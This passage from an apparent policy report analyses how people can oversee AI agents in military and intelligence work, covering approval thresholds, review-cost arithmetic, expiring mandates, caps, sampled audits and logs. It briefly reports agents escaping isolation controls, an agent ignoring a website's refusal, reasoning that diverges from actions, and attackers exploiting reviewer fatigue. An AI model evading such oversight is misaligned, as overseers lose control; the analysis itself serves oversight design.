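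This makes senior officials answerable for what AI does without reserving any particular decision to them. Monitoring with the power to correct is roughly equivalent to having a human on the loop. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because an agency can comply by staying within whatever the law currently permits. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

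The memorandum it replaced had been more specific. For example, Biden's framework barred agencies from issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they clearly warned readers. The White House ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, along with a classified annex, so some of the old restrictions may survive in documents that outsiders can't read.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

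Contracts can also reserve decisions to people if a supplier refuses to sell software for certain uses. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, although US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted it to accept any lawful use. On 3 March 2026, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain.

According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said the law hadn't caught up with the technology. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. The civil-society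 groups campaigning on Section 702 want Congress to stop such purchases, which they call the data broker loophole.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. It objected that a company's restrictions might stop a lawful mission. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included a case in which Claude wouldn't answer questions from an agency's researchers, and another in which Anthropic objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

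A commander can't easily plan around an unexpected refusal, but the Pentagon knew the two contract limits in advance and could have used another model for those tasks. An unreliable model can also kill people by selecting the wrong target. The two sides disagreed more about who should be able to forbid officers from using AI in these ways than about whether officers should do so.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon under a statute that defines a supply-chain risk by hostile intent. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a broader statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does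 it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the broader statute also required malicious intent.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree to rehear the case.

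Neither court ruled on whether a person must approve a target or a search. If suppliers must accept every lawful use, only law and government policy will still reserve decisions to people. Those laws and policies mostly protect particular databases and methods, but an agent can learn a great deal by combining sources that each need no approval.

### Who must decide

The table gives the position in late November 2026.

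| Decision | Who must take it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use US nuclear weapons | The president, with people in the loop for critical actions that inform or carry out the decision | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review; Congress's 2024 policy statement covers carrying it out |
| Whether to develop and field certain US autonomous weapons | Senior Pentagon officials | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text, update due) |
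| Whether an autonomous US weapon fires at a particular target | No specific person; commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate" judgement | Directive 3000.09 |
| Whether a US defence intelligence unit may collect unusually large or sensitive sets of Americans' data | The head of the unit or a delegate | Manual 5240.01 |
| Whether the FBI may search Section 702 data for an American | An FBI supervisor or attorney; the deputy director for certain political and media searches | Section 702 as amended in 2024 (lapsed, but collection continues under a court certification) |
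| Whether a UK intelligence agency may intercept someone's communications or hack a device | A secretary of state and a judicial commissioner | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 |
| Whether UK agencies may select bulk-intercepted content about someone in the British Islands | A secretary of state and a judicial commissioner | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 |
| Whether to act on a remote biometric match in the EU | At least two competent people, with exceptions | AI Act, Article 14 (from 2 December 2027; excludes military and national-security use) |
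| Which ship to photograph or which public web page to read next | No specific person | None of these rules, unless the choice involves protected data or an intrusive method |

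## How much discretion should an agent have?

No law requires a person to choose the next image or web page, so an organisation has to decide how much of that choice to give its agent. Some people want a person to approve every consequential act. Others want people to write a mandate and supervise the agent, and some would let machines act alone wherever waiting for a person means losing. Few hold the same view for every kind of decision.

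### Approval, supervision and full autonomy

The case for approval starts from how little a supervisor can do once a system is running. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, argues that someone on the loop will almost certainly be unable to pause, reflect and stop the machine, as Petrov could in 1983. An officer watching 2,000 decisions an hour has far less time than Petrov did. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, also argues for meaningful human control of the Pentagon's AI, and says the appealing phrase "human in the loop" simplifies what people actually do.

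Human reviewers can't approve everything, so someone has to identify the "consequential" decisions beforehand. This is difficult because an information-gathering agent's choices rarely look important one at a time.

People who favour supervision accept this limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve each action as agents' chains of actions grow longer. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Organisations could relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

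War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* applies mission command, the military practice of stating an intent and letting subordinates choose the means, to AI agents. Its writer runs dozens of agents as a hobby, with orders to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers do, and they keep working when he can't be reached. He argues that commanders must take responsibility for all the risk because an agent can't be answerable for anything. He risks only a bad purchase, though, so his experience is weak evidence for how much discretion armed forces should give agents.

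The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described to senators in May 2026 a case where approval may be impossible. An interceptor in space might hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, wants people to start in the loop and end up outside it. His company would benefit from that change, but drones can leave a crew only seconds to respond.

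In Ukraine, the case for autonomy also includes keeping drone operators alive. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, and that the defence minister ultimately wants full drone autonomy. In the nearer term, he wants to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country. That would take operators out of danger while still leaving decisions to them, so the danger isn't by itself an argument for removing human approval.

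Defense Secretary Hegseth's January strategy applies the case for speed to his whole department. The Department of War (2026) ordered monthly reports on how fast its main AI projects deploy, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability. The strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact", but a project's speed can be measured long before anyone knows whether it works.

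A 90-second deadline is a good reason to delegate an interception to a machine, but it is little reason to delegate decisions to an agent that orders commercial satellite images a day or two ahead. A single agent may have hours for one decision and seconds for the next, so it makes more sense to set discretion for each kind of action than for the agent as a whole.

### Adjustable autonomy

Elise Annett and James Giordano (2026), of the U.S. National Defense University, propose adjusting autonomy in this way, but by mission rather than by action. In their two-part essay *Losing the Loop*, which gives their own views, they first warn that software narrows people's choices by ranking and filtering what they see, and that commanders may then judge the results using data from the same software.

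The second part sets out five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, software gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. At the third, it carries out limited tasks while someone oversees it. At the fourth, it selects and acts within a defined mission, which is roughly what the maritime watch's agent does when it orders images under a mandate. At the highest, it adapts and acts on its own in complex surroundings, and people influence it through testing and doctrine.

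Annett and Giordano's proposal, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), requires a person's approval when an operation reaches a defined escalation threshold. It also requires outputs that people can interpret and logs that they can audit. It calls for more human involvement in high-risk situations and allows more autonomy, with safeguards, in urgent ones.

The proposal has no rule for whether risk or urgency takes priority when a situation involves both, as a missile attack does. It doesn't set any thresholds or report a test. The first part also claims that Directive 3000.09 requires human involvement in every operational use of AI, when the directive covers only weapons. But the proposal makes a valuable point that risk grows when people stop engaging with a system, which can happen at any level. A bored officer who approves every recommendation may provide less protection than a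 carefully written mandate.

### Reversible and irreversible acts

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argued in May 2026 that reviewers who rubber-stamp decisions add delay without adding safety. Its main example is computer security. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A repair that waits overnight for approval may therefore come too late.

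A reviewer can be useful without redoing the machine's work, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Software might search a thousand images for a tanker, and an officer can see in a few seconds that the hull it picked is half the right length. The article therefore oversimplifies when it argues that there is little point in using the machine if a reviewer redoes its work, and little point in having the reviewer otherwise. The writer accepts that people catch obvious errors of this kind, but doubts that they can verify the machine's reasoning at the speed of an operation.

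Approval can become a formality even when no AI is involved. The article cites a ProPublica investigation of Microsoft, which used engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems. Staff in the United States entered the engineers' changes, often without understanding them.

The writer rejects both full autonomy and full human control as general policies, and argues that organisations should either slow or narrow a system until people can properly review its actions, or admit that it decides by itself and design their controls accordingly. The choice should depend on whether people can reverse the system's actions and whether the effects could spread. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly recommends pausing for high-stakes or irreversible actions and letting routine work continue within declared limits.

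The U.S. Army requires reversibility in Project Griffin, which is meant to produce agents that respond to attacks on its networks. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, the Army wants an "undo" function for the agents' commands and a switch that stops pending actions within seconds. Administrators would also set the confidence level the software must reach before making a given response, from temporary firewall blocks to repairing flaws.

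### When to review first

A short calculation can combine harm, delay and the reviewer's skill. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, and *q* the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong action. Let *D* be the loss from the delay and *c* the resources the review uses, both in the same units as *L*.

If the agent acts without review, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. If a person reviews the action first, some wrong actions still get through, and the organisation pays for the delay and the review every time:

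*p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + *D* + *c*

Review is worthwhile when this total is lower than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to

*p* × *q* × *L* > *D* + *c*

The left side is the average harm a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. Reversibility affects *L*. If the officers can cancel a mistaken order an hour later at no cost, a review prevents little harm.

Suppose the watch's agent is wrong 5 percent of the time, and each review, including the delay, counts as a loss of 2 units. The table compares retasking a satellite with opening a sailor's private social-media account. All the numbers are invented.

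| Action | *L* | *q* | *p* × *q* × *L* | *D* + *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retask a satellite | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | Delegate |
| Open a private account | 1,000 | 0.6 | 30 | 2 | Review first |
| Open a private account, with an overloaded reviewer | 1,000 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 2 | Review barely pays |

Review is worthwhile when an action's potential harm exceeds about 67 units if the reviewer is alert, or 800 units if the reviewer is overloaded.

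An organisation can itself overload its reviewers by sending them too many actions to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The reviewer is fatigued by the 300th routine approval, and the paper finds that safety is highest when the system refers only some of its actions.

With the invented numbers, this effect could be large. Suppose an officer reviews only 20 account requests a day. Each review prevents 30 units of harm and costs 2, for a net benefit of 560 units a day. The watch then adds 400 retaskings a day to the officer's queue, and *q* falls to 0.05 for every review. The account reviews now have a net benefit of only 10 units a day, and the retasking reviews lose 790. The watch would be better off reviewing nothing, and far better off reviewing only the account requests.

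A low *q* doesn't make an action safe to delegate. When the reviewer is overloaded, each account request has an expected harm of 47.5 units with review and 50 without it. The rule only compares reviewing an action with letting it happen unreviewed. The watch could also reduce the reviewer's load or forbid the action, and it should forbid the action if the information is worth less than the remaining expected harm.

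*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a related formula to find what share of an agent's actions people should review. In its examples, they should review about a fifth of the actions if the expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, and 92 percent if the harm is 80 percent of that cost. The formula recommends some review even when each mistake costs less than a review, because mistakes spread through later actions that nobody has checked. This is a useful addition, since one retasking based on the wrong ship can lead to ten more. But the formula has no term for a reviewer who misses the mistake, so it will recommend too much review when reviewers are tired.

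### Where the rule fails

The rule requires a value for *p*, which may be unknown. An agent that has completed *n* supervised actions without an error could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. In the example, reviewing satellite retaskings is no longer worthwhile once the error rate is below 33 percent, and eight faultless actions are enough to show that. For private accounts, the error rate has to be below 0.33 percent, which takes about 900 faultless actions to show. Earned autonomy therefore works well when mistakes would be minor, but the evidence may take years to collect when they would be serious.

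Those 900 actions also have to resemble the next one. According to the War on the Rocks article, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older could do.

People may not agree on what counts as a risky action either. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labeled 125 agent actions by hand, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two officers could therefore put the same estimates into the formula and reach opposite answers.

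Shared errors, such as the outdated database entry behind the Minab strike, are a worse problem because the rule treats each action separately. A reviewer who checks the same database has almost no chance of catching such an error, even with an excellent record on other mistakes. *q* can therefore average 0.6 and still be zero for the errors that do the most harm.

Reviewers also reject some correct actions. If they do this with probability *r*, and a correct action is worth *B*, the expected loss from review rises by (1 − *p*) × *r* × *B*. Suppose the account holds information worth 100 units and reviewers wrongly refuse one good request in ten. That adds 9.5 units, bringing the total loss to 11.5. An alert reviewer, who prevents 30 units of harm, is still worth having, but the overloaded one no longer is.

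An agent can sometimes undo the technical step of an act but not its effect on other people. The Army's software could quickly lift a temporary firewall block, but the intruder would already know they had been noticed. The watch can cancel an image order, but the satellite company has already seen which ship interests it. If a patrol aircraft turns back after its radar has swept a foreign warship, the ship's captain may still report a provocation. Before calling an act reversible, officers need to ask what other people will have learned from it and how they might respond.

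Deleting files also does not always remove the knowledge gained from them. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, in which an AI system combines maintenance, supply and deployment records into a list of military weaknesses that none of the records contained. Each lookup had a small *L*, as with the sailor's crew list and port schedule.

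The most serious objection is that the rule gives the sailor's rights less protection when the officers are in a hurry. If they badly want the tanker found and put the harm from delay at 40 units, under the rule they would open the sailor's account without a review, since 30 is less than 40. The officers also chose the number for the sailor's loss, a loss they don't bear. People can use the rule to decide how to spend reviewers' time, but they should settle which acts are off limits before they do any arithmetic.

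### Sorting the watch's decisions

The officers could sort the agent's actions like this before the week begins:

| Category | What the agent does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated | Acts at once and records what it did | Comparing a ship's track with a port schedule; reading a public register; ordering a routine radar image within the budget |
| Escalated | Stops and hands the decision to an officer | A website refuses a request; an order would be the fifth radar pass over one strait that night; an order would leave a sanctioned tanker unseen for longer than the mandate allows; ten ships go silent within an hour |
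| Reserved | Supplies information and waits for a person | Opening a private account; sending the patrol aircraft; changing the priorities; giving a ship's position to another country |

In practice, escalated and reserved decisions differ in what happens when nobody answers. For each escalated decision, the officers can choose a default. If a satellite is about to pass, the agent might draw on a small reserve to take the image, and if a website has refused it, the agent should leave. For a reserved decision, the agent must always treat no answer as a refusal.

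The calculation showed only that someone should review the request to open a private account, which an officer could do in two minutes. The watch reserves the decision because of the sailor's rights, and the law may also require a warrant or a senior official's approval. Changing the priorities is also reserved because, as the Space Force's telescope operators said, people may have information the software lacks.

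It is harder to decide whether the agent should place routine image orders on its own. These orders usually do little harm, and an officer reviewing a single order can seldom tell that it is wrong. The officers could delegate most orders to the agent but list a few ships whose owners mustn't learn of the watch's interest, and have a person review any order for images of those ships.

The conditions for escalation have to be narrow. If 1 percent of the 2,000 hourly decisions meet them, one officer will receive 20 an hour and, under the simple queueing model, clear each in an average of six minutes, including its time in the queue. At 1.5 percent, the officer can no longer keep up.

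Officers may want to change the limits on an agent's discretion in a crisis. In April 2026 the Army held a wargame with executives from 14 technology companies, set during a cyber war in 2027. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether human involvement should vary with the situation. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum".

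Delay does more harm in a war, which favours delegation. But opponents also try harder to deceive the agent, which raises *p*, and a mistake is more likely to provoke a response, which raises *L*. War could therefore justify either more or less delegation, depending on the action. During a crisis, the watch might delegate more transponder checks but start escalating every image of a foreign warship. Only a person should be able to move an action off the reserved list, and the change should have an end date.

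### Army Cyber Command's board

Ceder reports in *Military Times* that Army Cyber Command personnel watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether the agents may do those tasks unsupervised.

Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people set up in April 2026, builds the agents. Each agent has the same role as a human member of the cyber force, such as data engineer or host analyst. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent has a job qualification record and trains to the same standard as people before going on a mission while a human watches. If it makes a mistake, it returns for retraining.

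Eubank's staff meet every day to set the agents' limits. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, he said they ask whether a risk is one that "a human should be answering" or one for an agent. In August, he said people were responsible for all of it. In October, MeriTalk reported that people were still checking every agent team's work daily, so the board had apparently not yet released any agent to work alone.

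The command hasn't published the board's criteria, such as how many errors it tolerates or which tasks it would never release. Roman (2025), in *Forging the Future*, mentioned an AI Governance Board at the command that oversaw ethics, compliance and deployment, and this may be the same board. At the time, the command planned to have semi-autonomous agents by 2033. By October 2026 the Army was about to award its first Project Griffin contracts, for software that could respond to attacks within limits that people set.

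Eubank says none of the agents has strayed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That is encouraging, but outsiders can't tell whether this record is more like eight faultless retaskings or 900 faultless account requests without knowing how many actions the agents took and how hard anyone tried to mislead them.

The pressure to release agents will probably grow. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. If a person can check work in a tenth of the time they would need to do it, reviewing those two days of output would take them two and a half weeks.

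It makes sense to qualify agents for one role at a time, but agents differ from human operators in how training affects them. An analyst who takes a refresher course is still the same analyst, but retraining an agent can change how it handles tasks it used to do well, so part of its record may no longer apply. Replacing the underlying model raises the same problem, and under Hegseth's strategy, the Pentagon should be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Army Cyber Command has so far avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost, so it may be able to keep one version long enough to learn how often it fails.

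## How can people supervise actions they do not review one by one?

Officers who delegate an action don't review it beforehand, but they can still limit what the agent can do, look for signs of trouble, check some of its work afterwards and stop it. Each of these methods misses some kinds of error, so a watch needs several.

### A mandate that expires

The maritime watch's mandate might be a single page that ranks the ships, lists the channels the agent may use, sets the image budget, and gives the longest time a sanctioned tanker may go unseen. It would also name the officer responsible for it and expire at a fixed time, such as Sunday at 8 a.m. If nobody has signed a new mandate by then, the agent stops ordering images but keeps receiving transponder broadcasts, because receiving them does little harm.

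The expiry date matters because a mandate can go out of date without anyone breaking it. Governments add ships to sanctions lists, and the admiral's priorities change. Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some support for careful instructions, but the case for an expiry date rests on reasoning alone.

Officers may renew a mandate without reading it. A renewal form that makes them enter the priorities again would take a few minutes and make this less likely. A mandate also leaves out whatever its writers took for granted. For example, its writers may not think to state that an agent should give up when a website refuses its request. OpenAI's agent didn't give up after such a refusal in Australia.

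### Access limits and caps

Software can enforce parts of the mandate. The agent sends its requests to satellite companies and databases through a separate program, which compares each request with a list of permissions and lets it through, blocks it, removes part of it or passes it to a person. Even if a web page deceives the agent, the program will block requests to any channel that isn't on the list.

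*Agent-Native Applications* reports tests of a prototype on three example applications, including emergency response and a supply chain. In 25 runs of each, the researchers showed every agent all the available tools, including those it had no permission to use. The agents attempted 187 forbidden actions, and the program blocked all of them. This is encouraging, but the researchers don't present it as a security evaluation. A script, rather than a person, approved every request that reached a human checkpoint, so the tests provide no evidence about human reviewers.

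A permission list doesn't separate good uses of a channel from bad ones. An order to photograph port A is permitted whether or not the tanker is there. Two permitted actions can also be harmful in sequence, as when an agent reads a confidential record and then sends a message to an outsider. The program also controls only the requests that pass through it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them.

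Caps limit how much an agent can do before anyone notices a mistake. If the agent opens 500 web pages an hour and the officers take four hours to notice that it is researching the wrong crew, it will have opened 2,000 pages. A cap of 50 an hour would reduce that to 200. The watch can also cap how much a single order can affect, for example by blocking any order that changes the plans for more than five ships.

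A cap has to cover the whole group of agents. Suppose an agent may start three helpers, and each helper may start three more. One agent can then become 13, and a limit of 25 tool calls per agent allows 325 calls in total. The sample specification in *Agent-Native Applications* limits the whole application to one dollar, three minutes and 40 calls to a language model. Software can enforce such limits easily, but a single harmful act can fit within any of them. An opponent can also use up a cap on purpose, as the smuggler did by having 40 fishing boats go silent.

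### Escalation conditions

The program that enforces the agent's limits can also check for some escalation conditions, such as a fifth radar pass over one strait. This is safer than relying on the agent to report them, because an agent that has misread the situation may also misjudge whether a condition has been met.

Earlier calculations showed that too many escalations can overload a reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this with a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one until reliability reaches 20 percent. When the limit was 25 reviews, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through if the software escalated everything, compared with 42 percent if it escalated 64 percent of actions.

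An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the software escalated 88 percent of routine actions, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones had a 40 percent chance of being approved. When it escalated only 26 percent of routine actions, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

These results follow from a fatigue curve that the paper assumes and hasn't fitted to real people. Its agreement score of 0.52 also comes from three reviewers simulated by a language model. The simulation is a good reason to test staff for this effect, but a watch team can't use it to decide what share of actions to escalate.

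### Summary displays

Officers who don't see each action still need to know how the week's work is going. A display could list the sanctioned tankers separately, with the time since each one's last confirmed sighting and the number of independent sources for its current position.

Showing people more detail about an agent's steps doesn't necessarily help them catch its errors. In the user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people missed small errors with serious effects when a display listed an agent's steps at length with summaries in between. The researchers then tried three other designs. Focusing on the agent's steps gave people useful context, but could also give them a reason to rely on the agent too much, since a list of sensible steps can make a wrong answer look well founded.

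Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the work while it is in progress. A display for watch officers might therefore show the final position first and let them open the evidence behind it.

Richard and colleagues describe another problem, using a maritime system much like the watch's. At a shift change, the system may pass on its inferences along with actual sightings without marking which is which. Suppose the agent infers at midnight that the tanker is in port A. At 8 a.m. the new officer sees a marker on port A that looks the same as one based on a radar image. A different symbol for inferred positions would help, provided the software chooses the symbol using the record of what each channel returned instead of the agent's own description.

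### Sampled review

Officers can learn about all of the agent's decisions by checking a random sample. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong and an officer checks 300, the chance of finding no errors is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the error rate *p* is about 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 checks is 5 percent. An officer who finds none can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. The checks take ten hours at two minutes each. But the agent makes 48,000 decisions a day, so an error rate of 1 percent would still mean 480 daily mistakes.

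The calculation also assumes that the officer recognises every error. If the officer catches only a share *s* of the errors, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *s* × *p*)³⁰⁰. When *s* is 60 percent, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.7 percent, or about 800 mistakes a day.

A sample of 300 is almost useless for finding rare errors, even with a perfect reviewer.

| How often the error occurs | Chance that 300 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Time at two minutes each |
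|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |

Serious actions need separate review because a random sample can miss them. Suppose the agent makes 20 changes a day to image orders for sanctioned tankers. A random sample of 300 decisions a day would include one of these changes about every eight days. An officer could check all 20 in 40 minutes each day.

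The agent also shouldn't be able to tell which decisions someone will check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a design in which one program answers questions, another flags suspicious answers, and a judge, who may be a person, reviews the flagged ones. Each unflagged answer also has a fixed chance of review. The software makes the random draw after the answer and the flagging decision are final, and hides it from both programs. A watch that uses a software monitor to flag suspicious orders could select unflagged orders for review in the same way, since the monitor may share the agent's blind spots.

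Random checks measure errors much better than they prevent them. Reviewers would have to check 90 percent of decisions at random to catch 90 percent of errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this work using a confidence score for each decision. A person reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and a small random share of the rest. If a random check finds an error, the software raises the threshold, so people review more. The software lowers the threshold slightly for each error found below it.

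Tests of the method included 7,040 chatbot responses to unsafe requests. A language model judged each response eight times, and the share of "safe" votes became the confidence score. The share of errors that escaped review stayed close to the chosen target, with fewer reviews than random checking would have needed. On a smaller set of responses, two of the three versions let through slightly more errors than the target allowed.

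The method's guarantee doesn't depend on the confidence scores being accurate, but it does depend on the number of errors. For the simplest version, the gap between the target and the expected share of errors that escape is at most

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / *n*

where *η* sets how fast the threshold moves, *γ* is the share of high-confidence decisions that people check, and *n* is the expected number of errors. With *η* at 0.1 and *γ* at 1 percent, this is 110/*n*. If the watch's agent makes 480 errors a day, the gap after a week is at most about three percentage points. If only one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the week contains about 34 errors and the limit is over 300 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors that limits mistakes as a share of all decisions. But they assume that the reviewer is always right, and their main formula counts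 a wrong port schedule and an intrusion into a sailor's account as one error each.

### The FBI's compliance rates

Reviews of the FBI's searches of Section 702 data are an example of people checking how others gather information. HSToday reports that an internal audit found 96 percent of searches compliant after reforms in 2021 and 2022, a 14 percent improvement on a pre-reform audit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate* puts the rate at about 98 percent for 2023 and attributes most violations to labelling mistakes. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* later reported 98.9 percent compliance for reviewed searches about Americans.

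These percentages apply to the unreviewed searches only if reviewers chose their samples at random, and different audits may not be comparable. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) examined the same searches. According to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025), the office said that one year of data couldn't show that the problems were "entirely in the past".

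A high compliance rate is also less reassuring when an agent works this fast. If 1.1 percent of the watch's lookups broke the rules, there would be 528 violations a day. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General notes that compliance improved after FBI leaders allowed only attorneys to approve searches about Americans. This is some evidence that qualified people should review sensitive actions separately, though other reforms may have contributed to the improvement.

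### Stopping and recovery

Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause one workflow, withdraw access to a tool, roll back actions that haven't yet taken effect, or switch to manual operation. If an officer can only shut the agent down, they may hesitate to act on a suspicion because doing so would leave 1,000 ships unwatched. Being able to suspend just the image orders would make acting less disruptive.

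Recovery is easier if the agent delays its actions. It could hold each image order until shortly before the satellite company's deadline, giving officers hours to cancel it at no cost, but another customer may buy the slot first. The officers also need a plan for manual operation, which might cover only the 50 sanctioned tankers. Reid and colleagues suggest always leaving some decisions to people, partly to keep them in practice.

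According to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, FBI staff involved in a noncompliant search immediately lose access to the raw data, pending review. An organisation can suspend an agent's access in the same way, but suspending one copy achieves little if 50 others run the same model with the same instructions.

Stopping an agent also does not remove the false information it has recorded. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent's memory can hold an outdated record alongside the corrected one, with no way to tell which is right. Other agents may act on their own copies before a correction reaches them. Officers therefore need good records so that they can trace where a false claim went.

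### Logs for later inquiry

For each action, a log should record the time, the request, the sources behind it, the version of the mandate in force and anyone who approved it. The program that enforces the limits should write this log, because an agent can't report a mistake it hasn't recognised. People have a similar problem. GAO (2026), the congressional auditor, found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of the rules on assessments, an early form of inquiry, which the FBI noted probably undercounts them. The Justice Department also audits a sample of national-security assessments at each field office, but only about every four years, and the watch's agent would make 70 million decisions in that time.

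Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. Reid and colleagues consider this reasoning useful evidence but warn that it doesn't always match what the agent acts on. Investigators can test the stated reasoning by replaying a decision from the recorded data with one item changed, such as a forum post, to see whether the agent makes the same choice. Richard and colleagues caution that a replay covers only what the log captured, so it can't show how the whole system would behave.

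Reid and colleagues suggest testing logs by asking reviewers to use them to reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work, why it happened, and where someone could have intervened. If three officers give different accounts of the same night, the log needs improvement. Logs also carry a privacy risk, because a full record of what the agent read about a sailor is another copy of the sailor's data. *Agent-Native Applications* recommends support for removing sensitive content and limiting how long an organisation keeps it.

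### One bad retasking

Suppose the officers sign a mandate on Monday that no sanctioned tanker may go unseen for more than 24 hours. Their latest image of one tanker is from 6 a.m. on Tuesday. The agent has booked a radar pass for 2 a.m. on Wednesday over the strait where it expects the tanker to be.

At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the agent reads a false forum post claiming that the tanker has docked in port A, and moves the radar pass there. The software allows the order because it uses a permitted satellite company and stays within the budget and the caps. An escalation condition should have stopped the order, because the change will leave the tanker unseen for more than 24 hours. But the condition relies on the agent's plan, which counts the image of port A as a sighting of the tanker. For the same reason, the display shows every sanctioned tanker on schedule.

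At 5.30 p.m. an officer begins the daily review of order changes for sanctioned tankers and sees that this change was based on a single forum post. The day's random sample had a 0.6 percent chance of including it. The officer cancels the image of port A and suspends the agent's image orders for sanctioned tankers, but lets its other work continue.

At 5 p.m., another customer had bought the slot over the strait. The intervention window was therefore three hours long, but the officer took three and a half hours to notice the mistake. Cancelling the order saved the cost of a useless image but didn't recover the lost slot. Another company could image the area at 5 a.m. By then, a tanker sailing at 12 knots could be 36 nautical miles from its 2 a.m. position, so the officers paid for a wider image. They found the ship an hour before the 24-hour limit.

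They then search the log for other decisions based on the forum post. A second agent had copied the claim and stopped checking for the tanker near the seabed cable, so they correct its record too. They change the escalation condition so that only a confirmed image counts as a sighting, and start reviewing these order changes every two hours. On that schedule, an officer would have seen the bad order by 4 p.m., with an hour left to reverse it.

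### Testing the supervisors

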